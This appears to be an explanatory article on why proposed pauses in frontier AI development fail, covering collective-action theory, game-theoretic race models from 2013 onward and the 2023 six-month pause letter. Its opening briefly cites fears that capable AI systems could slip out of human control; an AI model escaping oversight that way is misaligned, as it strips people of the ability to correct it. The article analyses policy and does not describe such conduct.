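# Why AI pauses are promised but not carried out: collective-action problems from the first race models to December 2026

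## What a pause is, and four reasons why actors who want one may not stop

A pause in artificial intelligence (AI) is a halt to training or developing AI systems above a stated level of capability, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Researchers, campaigners and politicians have proposed pauses since 2023, mostly because they fear that very capable systems could slip out of human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. Some people who build these systems also say they would rather go slower. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites *Pacing the frontier*, a July 2026 statement from 1,386 employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems. The heads of several such companies offered that year to slow down if their rivals would, but apart from short delays, the companies have kept building.

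The usual explanation is that a pause is unachievable, which can mean at least three things. Some people mean that the actors who matter do not want a pause, because they think the danger is small or the prize too large. Others mean that many companies and governments want one but none will go first. A third group means that even if the parties wanted a pause and were willing to start one, no one could enforce their agreement. Answering one of these claims does not answer the others. Showing that inspectors could count AI chips, for example, helps address enforcement but gives a government no reason to want a pause.

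Proposals also differ in what the parties would agree to. The open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to halt their largest training runs for at least six months, proposed a pause. Pacing, or a slowdown, limits the speed of capability development without stopping it, for example through a rule on how often companies may train a bigger model. Outsiders can, at least in principle, see when someone breaks a pause, but pacing requires the parties to agree first on how to measure speed. A conditional pause is a promise to stop if named rivals stop too, or if AI systems reach a stated level of danger. It requires nothing of its author until the condition is met, so the promise alone is weak evidence that the author would keep it.

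Even actors who sincerely want to stop may not do so, for four reasons. Each may prefer to leave stopping to the others. The few who gain from going on may be better organised than the many who would gain from a halt. It may be impossible for any of them to make a promise the others have reason to believe. And each may fear the consequences of stopping alone. Economists and political scientists had described all four problems by the late 1970s, when writing about tariffs, navies and trade unions.

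### Free riders and organised minorities

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson rejected the assumption, held by most social scientists of his time, that people with a common interest will act together to further it. A good is collective for a group if, once one member has it, nobody can feasibly keep it from the rest. Members can therefore free ride, enjoying the benefit of others' effort or restraint without contributing any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains the reasoning: if the supply is inadequate, one person's contribution will not make it adequate, and if it is adequate, that person can have the good without contributing. Olson concluded that large groups fail to serve their common interests unless somebody coerces the members or offers them a separate private reward, even when the members agree unanimously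 about the goal and how to reach it. A collective-action problem, in which each member acting in its own interest leaves all worse off than they could be, can therefore arise without disagreement or bad faith.

His main example is a competitive industry. Every firm would like a higher price, and the price would rise if all of them cut output. A firm that cuts output alone barely raises the price and has less to sell, so it does worse than if it hadn't. Similarly, an AI company that stops alone loses its place in the market and still faces the danger from everyone else's systems.

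Each firm might hold back because it can foresee that its own cheating will set off everyone else's. Olson argued that this doesn't work in a large group, where no one notices a single cheat, but frontier developers are few and watch each other closely. His predictions depended on whether members notice each other's conduct. If one member gains so much from the good that it would provide it alone, the group will probably get it. If no member gains that much but each one's conduct visibly affects the others, he called the outcome indeterminate. He considered failure certain, without coercion or outside rewards, only in groups so large that no member can perceive what another contributes. His argument therefore doesn't prove that a handful of companies could never restrain themselves.

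Olson also distinguished between inclusive and exclusive goods, which helps explain why a pause is even harder for companies. A tax cut for an industry is inclusive, because a firm that enjoys it without having lobbied takes nothing from the firms that did. A cartel's high price is exclusive, because one firm outside the cartel can expand until it has taken every sale the members gave up. A cartel therefore usually needs every firm to join, and each firm, knowing this, can hold out for a bigger share. A pause has features of both, since any safety it provides benefits everyone, including holdouts, while whoever keeps going can take the customers and investors that the paused companies give up. Olson allowed one exception, for a holdout whose costs rise so steeply with output that it cannot expand enough to ruin the agreement. A laboratory without the chips to serve its rivals' customers might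 fit that description.

By the same reasoning, a few large firms can organise a lobby more easily than millions of consumers can, because each firm can see what its contribution buys. Of the 1,247 organisations that Olson counted in a congressional index of American lobbies from the late 1940s, 825 represented business. Many of the trade associations were tiny. Among 421 in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. He contrasted them with the groups that suffer in silence, including taxpayers, consumers and the many people with an interest in peace. Voters who would like AI to slow down seem to be in much the same position. Olson did not think that business always wins. Business as a whole is also a large and badly organised group, and he judged its general associations no stronger than the big unions or the farm lobby. A single industry has the advantage on the questions that matter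 most to it, which for frontier developers would include any rule on how fast they may develop AI.

Large groups do organise when membership brings private benefits. In Olson's day, the American Medical Association helped its members fight malpractice suits and sent them a journal, and he argued that its political power was a by-product of such services. In a footnote on utopian movements, he added that if a benefit is incalculably large, even a minuscule increase in the chance of getting it can justify one person's effort, and a big group may then behave like a small one. He doubted that this was the best way to theorise about utopians. The same reasoning applies to people who expect AI to kill everyone, since even a minuscule reduction in that risk could justify one person's effort.

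### Promises without courts, and the fear of stopping alone

A handful of companies, or two governments, might overcome free riding by making a deal, but if the deal left anyone an incentive to cheat, they would need promises that each could believe. Such promises can be hard to make even for people who badly want to, a difficulty known as the problem of credible commitment. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly keep silent afterwards but has no way to bind himself to do so. In ordinary business, courts solve this problem by enforcing promises. Schelling pointed out that a corporation benefits from its right to be sued, because without it the corporation could not make a binding promise to repay and no one would lend it money. Nations, he noted, have no simple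 and universal way to commit themselves.

An agreement also can't be enforced if no one can observe whether it is being kept. If a country agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible", its partners can't measure whether it has done so. Schelling concluded that bargains often have to set an arbitrary limit on something visible that stands in for what matters. A promise not to build dangerous AI is like the promise about exports. A promise not to train a model on more than a stated number of chips is closer to what he had in mind, though it will forbid some harmless work and allow some dangerous work.

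Vague wording damages promises of the form "we will stop if" in a different way. Schelling argued that if the limits in a threat are vague, both the side that made the threat and the side that provoked it will want to avoid the unpleasant consequence when the time comes to act, and everyone can foresee this. A company that has to judge whether its own model has crossed a vaguely worded danger line is in much the same position.

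Where no court can enforce a deal, he suggested dividing it into small steps. Two people who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross, on condition that the other gives too, may both hold back. If they give in small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment, and both can see the value of continued trust. A series of short joint pauses would apply the idea to AI. The method works only if each side cares more about the next instalment than about cheating on the current one. A side that expects a few months of cheating to give it a decisive lead may not care about the next instalment at all.

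Fear can make an agreement fail even when no party wants to cheat. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used the term security dilemma for the fact that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. The others then respond in kind. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that strong could also cut off any other country's trade and colonies. The British had trouble seeing this. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, assured the king that Germany ran no risk comparable to Britain's, since "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin," but the fleet still threatened German merchant shipping. Even when a state's current intentions are good, others have reason to fear it, because a government cannot bind its successors.

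Jervis argues that the security dilemma is driven most strongly by how much a state would lose if it held back and its rival did not. His example was the American dispute over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. The two camps could have agreed entirely about Soviet intentions and still disagreed about the programme.

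Jervis also found a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. Its author compared three cases: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both build. He concluded that Britain should build, but he left out the case in which neither does. Jervis thought this omission strongly biased the analysis.

### One table, three games

A game-theory table includes the missing case. Two players, which can be companies or governments, must each choose to pause or race without knowing what the other will choose. A higher number means a better outcome for that player, counting everything the player cares about, including money and safety.

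| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 each | 3 each | 2 each |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each | 3 each |
| One races alone: the racer gets | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| One races alone: the pauser gets | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other player pauses, racing scores 4 and pausing 3; if the other races, racing scores 1 and pausing 0. So both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both paused. Joint racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. Trust doesn't help, because a player who is certain that the other will pause still gains a point by racing.

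In the prisoner's dilemma, a pause needs enforcement, with a penalty larger than the one point a player gains by cheating. A fine of 2 on whoever races alone cuts that player's payoff from 4 to 2 and turns the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game. If inspectors catch only half of the cheats, the fine has to be 4 to have the same average effect. This is one reason so much of the argument about pauses concerns verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

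Repetition can sometimes deter cheating as a fine would. Suppose that the two players choose repeatedly, and that each pauses until the other races, and then races for ever. A player who cheats gains 1 extra point once, then gets 1 point a round instead of 3. If *d* is the weight that a player gives to each round relative to the one before it, cheating brings no net gain when 2*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 1, or *d* is at least one third. Such reciprocity requires that there be a next round. It also requires players to be able to tell cooperation by others from defection, as the political scientist Kenneth Oye pointed out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985).

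In the assurance game, which game theorists also call the stag hunt, the lone racer gets 2 instead of 4. Perhaps it regards a lead in unsafe AI as worth less than a world in which neither side has built any. The best reply to a pause is now to pause, because 3 beats 2, and the best reply to racing is still to race, because 1 beats 0. Both pausing is an equilibrium and so is both racing. What a player should do depends on the probability, *p*, that it gives to the other's pausing:

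- Pausing brings 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p* on average.
- Racing brings 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* on average.

Pausing is the better choice only if 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, so *p* must be above one half. A player who thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that the other will pause should race, even though it would most like both to pause. The other player is making the same calculation about the first. Jervis described how a hunter who voices his suspicions gives the others a reason to leave their posts, which makes it more sensible for him to leave his own.

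Here the remedy is reassurance, and the players need less of it if they can change the payoffs. Raising the lone pauser's payoff from 0 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from one half to one third, as does raising the value of a joint pause from 3 to 4. Inspection acts on *p* directly. Jervis also warned against the opposite mistake of trying to reassure a player who would take the payoff of 4 for racing while the other pauses. British leaders of the 1930s treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances, and their policy of reassuring him helped destroy Europe.

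Deadlock looks the same to an observer, because both players race. Each player scores higher by racing whatever the other does, getting 4 instead of 2 if the other pauses and 3 instead of 0 if the other races. But each also prefers the joint race, at 3, to the joint pause, at 2, so their racing is not a failure to cooperate. Neither would sign an agreement to pause, even with a perfect inspection system.

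In the deadlock column, only a change in beliefs about the danger or the prize would alter the outcome. Suppose both players come to believe that any racing carries a chance *h* of a disaster that leaves both with 0. Joint racing is then worth 3(1 − *h*) and lone racing 4(1 − *h*), while the joint pause is still worth 2. Once *h* passes one third, joint racing is worth less than joint pausing, and the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. Once it passes one half, lone racing is also worth less than joint pausing, and they are in an assurance game. But more danger does not always make agreement easier. If joint racing becomes worse for each player than pausing alone, the game becomes what Jervis calls Chicken, in which each side tries to look so determined to race that the other gives way.

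Researchers dispute which of these games describes AI. They assume the payoffs and defend them with arguments about what companies and states want. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that every actor, including the current leaders, would be better off if all held back than if all accelerated, because none of them can know who would win. That would rule out deadlock. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives each side 5 if neither races, 3 to a lone racer and 0 to the side left behind, with a joint race worth somewhere between 0 and 3. This is an assurance game, and with those numbers a player needs at most 60 per cent confidence that the other will hold back to expect a better result from doing the same. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, so the same two companies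 could be playing both at once. The two sides may also value the outcomes differently, so a government that strongly favours a joint pause may face one that strongly opposes it.

Whether a race is a deadlock can depend on how far ahead the players look. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two reckless players get 2 each in a single round and two careful players get 1 each. If only one player is reckless, that player gets 2.4 and the careful one gets 0.6. Each round is a deadlock, but risk builds up over the whole race. Two players who are careful throughout can expect 59 each, while two who are reckless throughout can expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. Joint recklessness is therefore worse than joint care once the accumulated risk exceeds about 13 per cent, even though being reckless gives a player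 more in every round, whatever the other does.

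## The first models of an AI race, 2013 to 2023

The payoff tables let each player pause or race, but the first formal models of an AI race had no option to pause. They assumed that everyone races and predicted how much safety the racers would give up to win.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later researchers extended or disputed. The paper began as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and became a journal article in 2016. The model assumes that the first true AI will be so powerful that each team badly wants to finish first, and that whether this AI causes a disaster depends on how much its builders skimped on precautions.

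### How teams trade safety for speed

The model assigns each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose safety level *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. For example, a team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 1.0. It beats a more capable team with a capability of 1.8 and a safety level of 0.9, which scores 0.9, but its AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

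A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. Teams don't mind who wins if enmity is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if it is 1. The model leaves out teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's success.

The maximum capability, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Skipping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which seldom changes who wins if capabilities range up to 10 but nearly always does if they range only up to 0.1. In the latter case, bitter rivals take almost no precautions.

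Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. In one example, there are two teams, µ is 2 and enmity is 1.

In the first case, neither team knows its own capability or the other's. "Racing to the Precipice" described this as close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If both teams take full precautions and one then cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005. Winning is worth 1 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.005 on average. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, so it also loses 0.005 on average. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to lower its safety level, and the chance of disaster is zero.

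If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the equilibrium safety level is half the team's capability. A weak team takes more risk because it seldom wins, so the added risk seldom harms it. A team with the maximum capability of 2 is sure to win and takes full precautions. The more capable team still always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the average chance of disaster is one in three.

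When both capabilities are public, the leader can set its safety level no higher than its lead without risking being overtaken. If the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.3, the second team could score 1.3 by dropping every precaution, so the leader must keep its safety level down to 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If the same leader had known only its own capability, it would have chosen a safety level of 0.75 and run a 25 per cent risk. Public knowledge can also help. Had the second team's capability been 0.4, the leader would have known it could take full precautions and still win. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, though, public knowledge adds more risk in close races than it removes in lopsided ones, and the chance of disaster is 42 per cent.

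The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for other cases:

| What the teams know | Two teams, µ = 2, enmity 1 | Five teams, µ = 2, enmity 1 | Two teams, µ = 1, enmity 1 | Two teams, µ = 1, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Their own only | 33% | 67% | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 42% |

Public knowledge does the most harm, relative to private knowledge, when skill matters a lot. A dangerous outcome requires both teams to be weak if knowledge is private, but only requires them to be close in skill if it is public. Raising µ makes both situations rarer, but the chance of two weak teams falls much faster. At a µ of 10 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is about 1 per cent with private knowledge and 10 per cent with public knowledge. When enmity and µ are both low, public knowledge can be safer, as in the last column,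 because a second team that doesn't much mind losing has little reason to chase the leader.

Lower enmity always reduces the danger or leaves it at zero. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. With µ, the importance of skill, at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and just over 1 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

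Armstrong and colleagues suggested that rivals build trust, share discoveries or merge and, in some races, keep their capabilities secret. They added in a footnote that this secrecy could make agreements harder to reach. The advice on secrecy rests on a result about knowing what a rival can do. The model does not cover knowing that a rival has stopped, so the result does not show that checking for a pause would be harmful. Inspections could still accidentally reveal how close the rivals are, which would matter if the agreement later collapsed.

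### How much luck decides the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead gave each of two states a probability of winning that depends on the difference in their scores and on a number they called decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 0, each state has an even chance whatever the scores. A lead of 0.2 gives a 73 per cent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 5 and 98 per cent at 20.

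Decisive races are generally more dangerous, because cutting corners helps little when luck determines the winner. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge mostly helps, because some states learn that they are too far apart to bother racing hard. The 2013 warning about public knowledge therefore holds for races in which a small lead is nearly sure to win.

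A race may become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of what a bomb would require. The United States spent 0.4 per cent of its national income on the project in 1944, and later tested the bomb although some of the physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows the same course, restraint will be easier early on, when nobody knows how much an extra month of work matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warned that hype about rapid, certain progress could add to the danger by making a race look more decisive than it is.

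They illustrated the effect of information with four Cold War cases. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and the United States, a close second, hurried its neglected satellite programme and reached orbit within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced to match it. Argentina and Brazil were publicly known to be far behind the nuclear powers, and they did not race for the bomb. In the missile race, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages," and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the Americans built fast. By the time they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

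These cases fit the model, but they illustrate it more than they test it, because there is only one for each combination of gap size (small or large) and knowledge (public or private). The missile race is also an odd example of skimping on precautions, because most of its danger came from the number of missiles.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also relaxed the 2013 model's assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In one extension, the loser's tests can cause one too, and both states then take fewer precautions. Each state's precautions now protect everyone a little and itself less than before, so each relies more on the other's precautions. This is Olson's free riding, applied to safety. The extension probably describes AI companies better than the original does, since several of them train and release powerful systems at about the same time.

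### When safety research backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models a race that unfolds over time. Two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state can deploy a version of it or wait until it understands the technology better. The strongest version it can build is also the one it understands least. If a state reaches the third and highest level of knowledge, it can deploy the technology without danger. Waiting therefore has value, but the other state may win in the meantime.

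In this setting, making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one example, one state leads and enmity is 0.3. If deploying the strongest available version carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster, both states always deploy it. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind may hold back. Above 20 per cent, the leader may wait too, and if the states draw level they deploy only a weaker version that they understand better. A safety advance that cuts the risk from just over 17 per cent to just under it raises the chance that the race ends in disaster, because the states use the technology much more freely. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation.

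Safety research does help once the risk is low enough that everyone is already deploying the strongest version. That point comes sooner between bitter rivals, who will accept more risk to avoid losing. Stafford and colleagues suggested that researchers might sometimes hold back small safety advances until they add up to a large one. The percentages depend on the example's inputs, and the calculation assumes that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available. The mechanism still matters for any plan to pause until AI is safe enough, because one side could decide to resume after a partial advance, while much of the danger remained.

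They also disputed that close races are always the most dangerous. If enmity is high and the state that is behind has a technology with some chance of working, it may gamble on deploying it. In one of their examples, such a state runs an 11 per cent risk of disaster each time it deploys, but if it caught up, it could deploy something equally powerful at a risk of 1 per cent. Helping it catch up would make the race safer. But when enmity is moderate, or the state is too far behind to have much chance, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. So neither a large lead nor a close race is safe in itself, and third countries that help one side could reduce or increase the danger.

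### When rules against unsafe work help

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when racing developers should be made to take precautions. In its model, developers work through a series of rounds towards a large final prize. Careful developers spend resources on precautions and move at normal speed, while careless ones move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. A third kind starts out careful, then copies what its rival did in the previous round. Developers tend to imitate those who are doing well rather than calculate an equilibrium, and the model tracks which conduct spreads.

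Suppose the race is short, the prize dwarfs anything earned along the way, and careless developers move one and a half times as fast. Score the outcome at 1 each if both are careful, and let *p* be the chance of a setback. A careless developer facing a careful one wins the whole prize in two thirds of the time, which is worth 3(1 − *p*), and the careful one gets almost nothing. Two careless developers share the prize and get 1.5(1 − *p*) each. All three games from the payoff tables appear as *p* rises:

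- Below one third, the developers do better when both are careless. This is a deadlock.
- Between one third and two thirds, both would prefer joint care, but each gains by being careless whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- Above two thirds, being careful is the best reply to a careful rival. This is an assurance game.

Carelessness still spreads at the lower risks within the assurance game, up to about 78 per cent. From that point, a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless is better off being careful. Han and colleagues concluded that in a short race, rules against careless work improve the outcome only when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent. Developers become careful without rules when the risk is higher, and when it is lower, rules slow progress that would leave the developers better off. With more than two developers, rules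 also help at higher risks, because one of the group is likely to be careless and win.

The argument against rules at low risk does not carry over to the dangers that lead people to propose a pause, because Han and colleagues measured the average benefit to the developers. In the main version of their model, a setback hurts only the careless developer. In another version the racers share the damage, but harm to everyone else still doesn't count. A 30 per cent risk that a company loses its investment may be worth taking, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to a 30 per cent risk of a catastrophe for the public.

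In a long race, the prize is far off and developers earn most of their money from each round's products. Developers in such a race usually become careful without intervention, and Han and colleagues found cases in which they were more careful than was in their own interest. The threat that a rival will copy a careless move also makes carelessness less attractive when many rounds remain, but it does not change the outcome of a short race.

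### Talk of a race, and what makes cooperation likelier

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that describing AI development as a race could create risks, in addition to those from the competition itself. Governments and companies were increasingly using this language, sometimes in a military context. Rhetoric had contributed to an arms race before, when Khrushchev boasted that the Soviet Union was producing missiles like sausages, although it was behind the United States. The paper names conflict and corner-cutting on safety and governance among the dangers. It also considers how researchers could respond and how else people might describe AI development.

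In an assurance game, talk of a race could help cause one. A government that keeps hearing that its rival will never stop may lose confidence that holding back is safe, and speed up instead. Its rival then has real evidence of a race. In a deadlock, the talk would change nothing. Han and colleagues acknowledged that their model left out rhetoric, which they said might strongly influence a race. Criticism of race rhetoric continues in an anthology published by the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge, which argues that the picture of a race for supremacy hides the political and economic conditions that shape how AI develops.

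In 2019, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield examined the conditions for cooperation between AI companies. Like Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, they did not use a formal model. The assurance game can help identify which conditions would matter. More trust and better payoffs for pausing would help, as the earlier arithmetic showed, and so would lower payoffs for racing. Halving a lone racer's payoff, from 2 to 1, lowers the confidence that each side needs from one half to one third. Halving each side's payoff in a joint race, from 1 to 0.5, has the same effect.

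A government could cut the reward for racing alone, for example by refusing to buy systems from a company that broke an agreement. The loss from stopping alone is harder to reduce as long as customers and investors can move to a rival.

### Why these models cannot settle whether a pause would hold

In Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*, each team sets its safety level once, without seeing what the others have chosen, and some team always builds the AI. No team can stop, watch whether the others follow and start again if they don't. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) observe in *Racing to Ruin* that such a static model leaves out the problems of monitoring rivals and coordinating over time. Armstrong and colleagues mentioned that teams might agree to move away from a dangerous equilibrium but did not model such an agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues left agreements over time to future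 work.

The models with several rounds come closer to representing a pause but still fall short. The developers in Han and colleagues' model can respond to a careless rival only by becoming careless too, and none of them can leave the race. The states in Stafford and colleagues' model can wait, but each bases its decision only on what the two sides currently know, so it cannot reward a rival for having held back last year or punish one for having cheated. Anyone who cites these models as proof that a pause must fail is relying on their assumptions, which exclude the responses that might sustain one.

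*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, is an early model that includes a bargain between two states. The state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries. The pact can sometimes hold without a court or world government to enforce it, because each side does better by keeping it. When the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. A joint pause differs from this bargain because both states stop and the one behind gets no compensation for staying behind.

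## The six-month pause letter of 2023 and why it was dismissed

The early race models do not include a request for developers to stop. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, made such a request in an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released GPT-4 earlier that month.

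### What the letter asked for, and who signed

The Future of Life Institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors." If the companies could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The laboratories would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the rules should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt." Other AI research could continue. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) added that very few actors could train models of that size.

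Part of the institute's argument came from OpenAI, which had written in February that "at some point" the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models. The institute replied that this point had come.

More than 1,100 people signed the letter at first (Kahn, 2023), and the total reached 27,565 by 5 May. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, three DeepMind scientists and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Anh Han and Gillian Hadfield, who had all written about AI races, also signed. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not, so nearly all the signatures came from people who had no large training run to stop.

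### What happened next

In *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*, Mollman (2023) reports that an interviewer asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, why he couldn't just email his engineers and tell them to pause. "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" he replied. He saw no way to make a pause work without governments. Microsoft declined to comment.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained in April that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause," as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He also said that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4, and in May he told a Senate subcommittee that it had no plans to start on GPT-5 in the next six months. If so, a promise not to train GPT-5 for six months would have restricted OpenAI very little, but the company declined to make one and so remained free to change its plans.

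No government imposed a moratorium. Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office, said people were talking about pulling the plug, but she wasn't sure there was a single plug. A campaign group asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. Senators were more interested in licensing. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the May hearing, Altman agrees with Senator Lindsey Graham that an agency should license powerful systems and be able to revoke licences. IBM's witness opposed a new agency. Graham warned that no scheme would work unless it addressed China.

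At the end of May, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a different statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority." Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) printed the full 22-word text, which contains no call to stop any AI work.

Musk was starting a competitor. He had incorporated a new AI company about two weeks before the date on the letter, and he launched it in July as xAI. This wasn't necessarily hypocrisy, since someone in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely prefer that everyone stop and still race when they don't. He may also have had a less flattering motive, because a newcomer gains more than anyone from a halt that binds only the leaders. His signature is consistent with either explanation. By September, companies and consumers had only accelerated their adoption of AI, according to *Author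 of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023).

### Why critics said a pause would not work

The letter's critics also disagreed with one another. *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) collected their arguments within a day of the first news reports. Some rejected the fear behind the proposal. The linguist Emily Bender called it "unhinged A.I. hype," and the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected that a pause would do nothing about existing harms, such as misinformation and leaks of personal data. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, thought that only governments could enforce a pause and that their doing so would set a terrible precedent. Better inspections would not have persuaded any of these critics.

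Other critics argued that a pause would fail even if people wanted it. The investor Daniel Petre asked whether anyone thought the Chinese would stop if the American companies did. The institute replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they can't control. The point about catching up is reasonable for a six-month pause, but it gets weaker as the pause gets longer. It also doesn't address Pichai's worry about other companies.

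Three months before the letter, the researcher Katja Grace had made a better reply about China in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She argued that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down, because it can expect the Americans to accept. This works only if the American government wants to slow down, and in 2023 it had given little sign of that.

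Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, thought a six-month pause would not help because only the signatories would stop, and the whole world needed to, including China. He also asked Mallaby (2026), in *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Hassabis and his company, "Who would have monitored it?" The letter demanded a verifiable pause without explaining how anyone would verify it. In its FAQs, the institute suggested limiting the computation used in a training run, since most researchers considered this a good proxy for a model's power. This is the kind of visible limit Schelling had in mind, but the institute did not say who would measure the computation or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

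The institute also had to explain what six months could achieve. It conceded that the reforms it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" but hoped a pause would build the political will for them. Grace had argued that even a short delay is valuable, because safety researchers get more done and because politics and public opinion can change quickly, as they did in February 2020. That seems right, but the institute's position was still awkward, because it answered fears about China by pointing out how short the pause was, while nobody knew how to meet its safety standard in six months.

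### Would AI progress jump when the pause ended?

One of Hassabis's objections was that a pause could make things worse. He imagined a ten-year moratorium on AI during which chips and data centres kept improving. When it ended, a prodigy in his parents' garage would have the computing power of a whole data centre, and the competitors would be strangers rather than a few leaders who all know one another.

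The size of the jump depends on how long the pause lasts. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Better methods also reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that for image recognition it halves about every nine months. If both trends continued through a pause, the same money would go about 1.8 times as far after six months, and more than 100,000 times as far after ten years. The objection is therefore weak against the six-month pause that the letter requested, but it would be strong against a long pause that did not restrict chips or research.

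The ten-year figure is probably too high, because it is based on researchers finding better methods at full speed while unable to test them on a large model. Governments could also restrict chips, or raise the limit in steps at the end instead of removing it all at once. A large jump would leave people with less experience of the systems in between and let more people build dangerous ones, but the dangerous systems would arrive no sooner than they would have without a pause. Grace accepted that smoother progress might be safer and said she knew of no decisive analysis either way.

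Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone, also refused to sign, but he did so because he wanted far more than a six-month pause. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban and said countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce it.

### Free riders and thin ice

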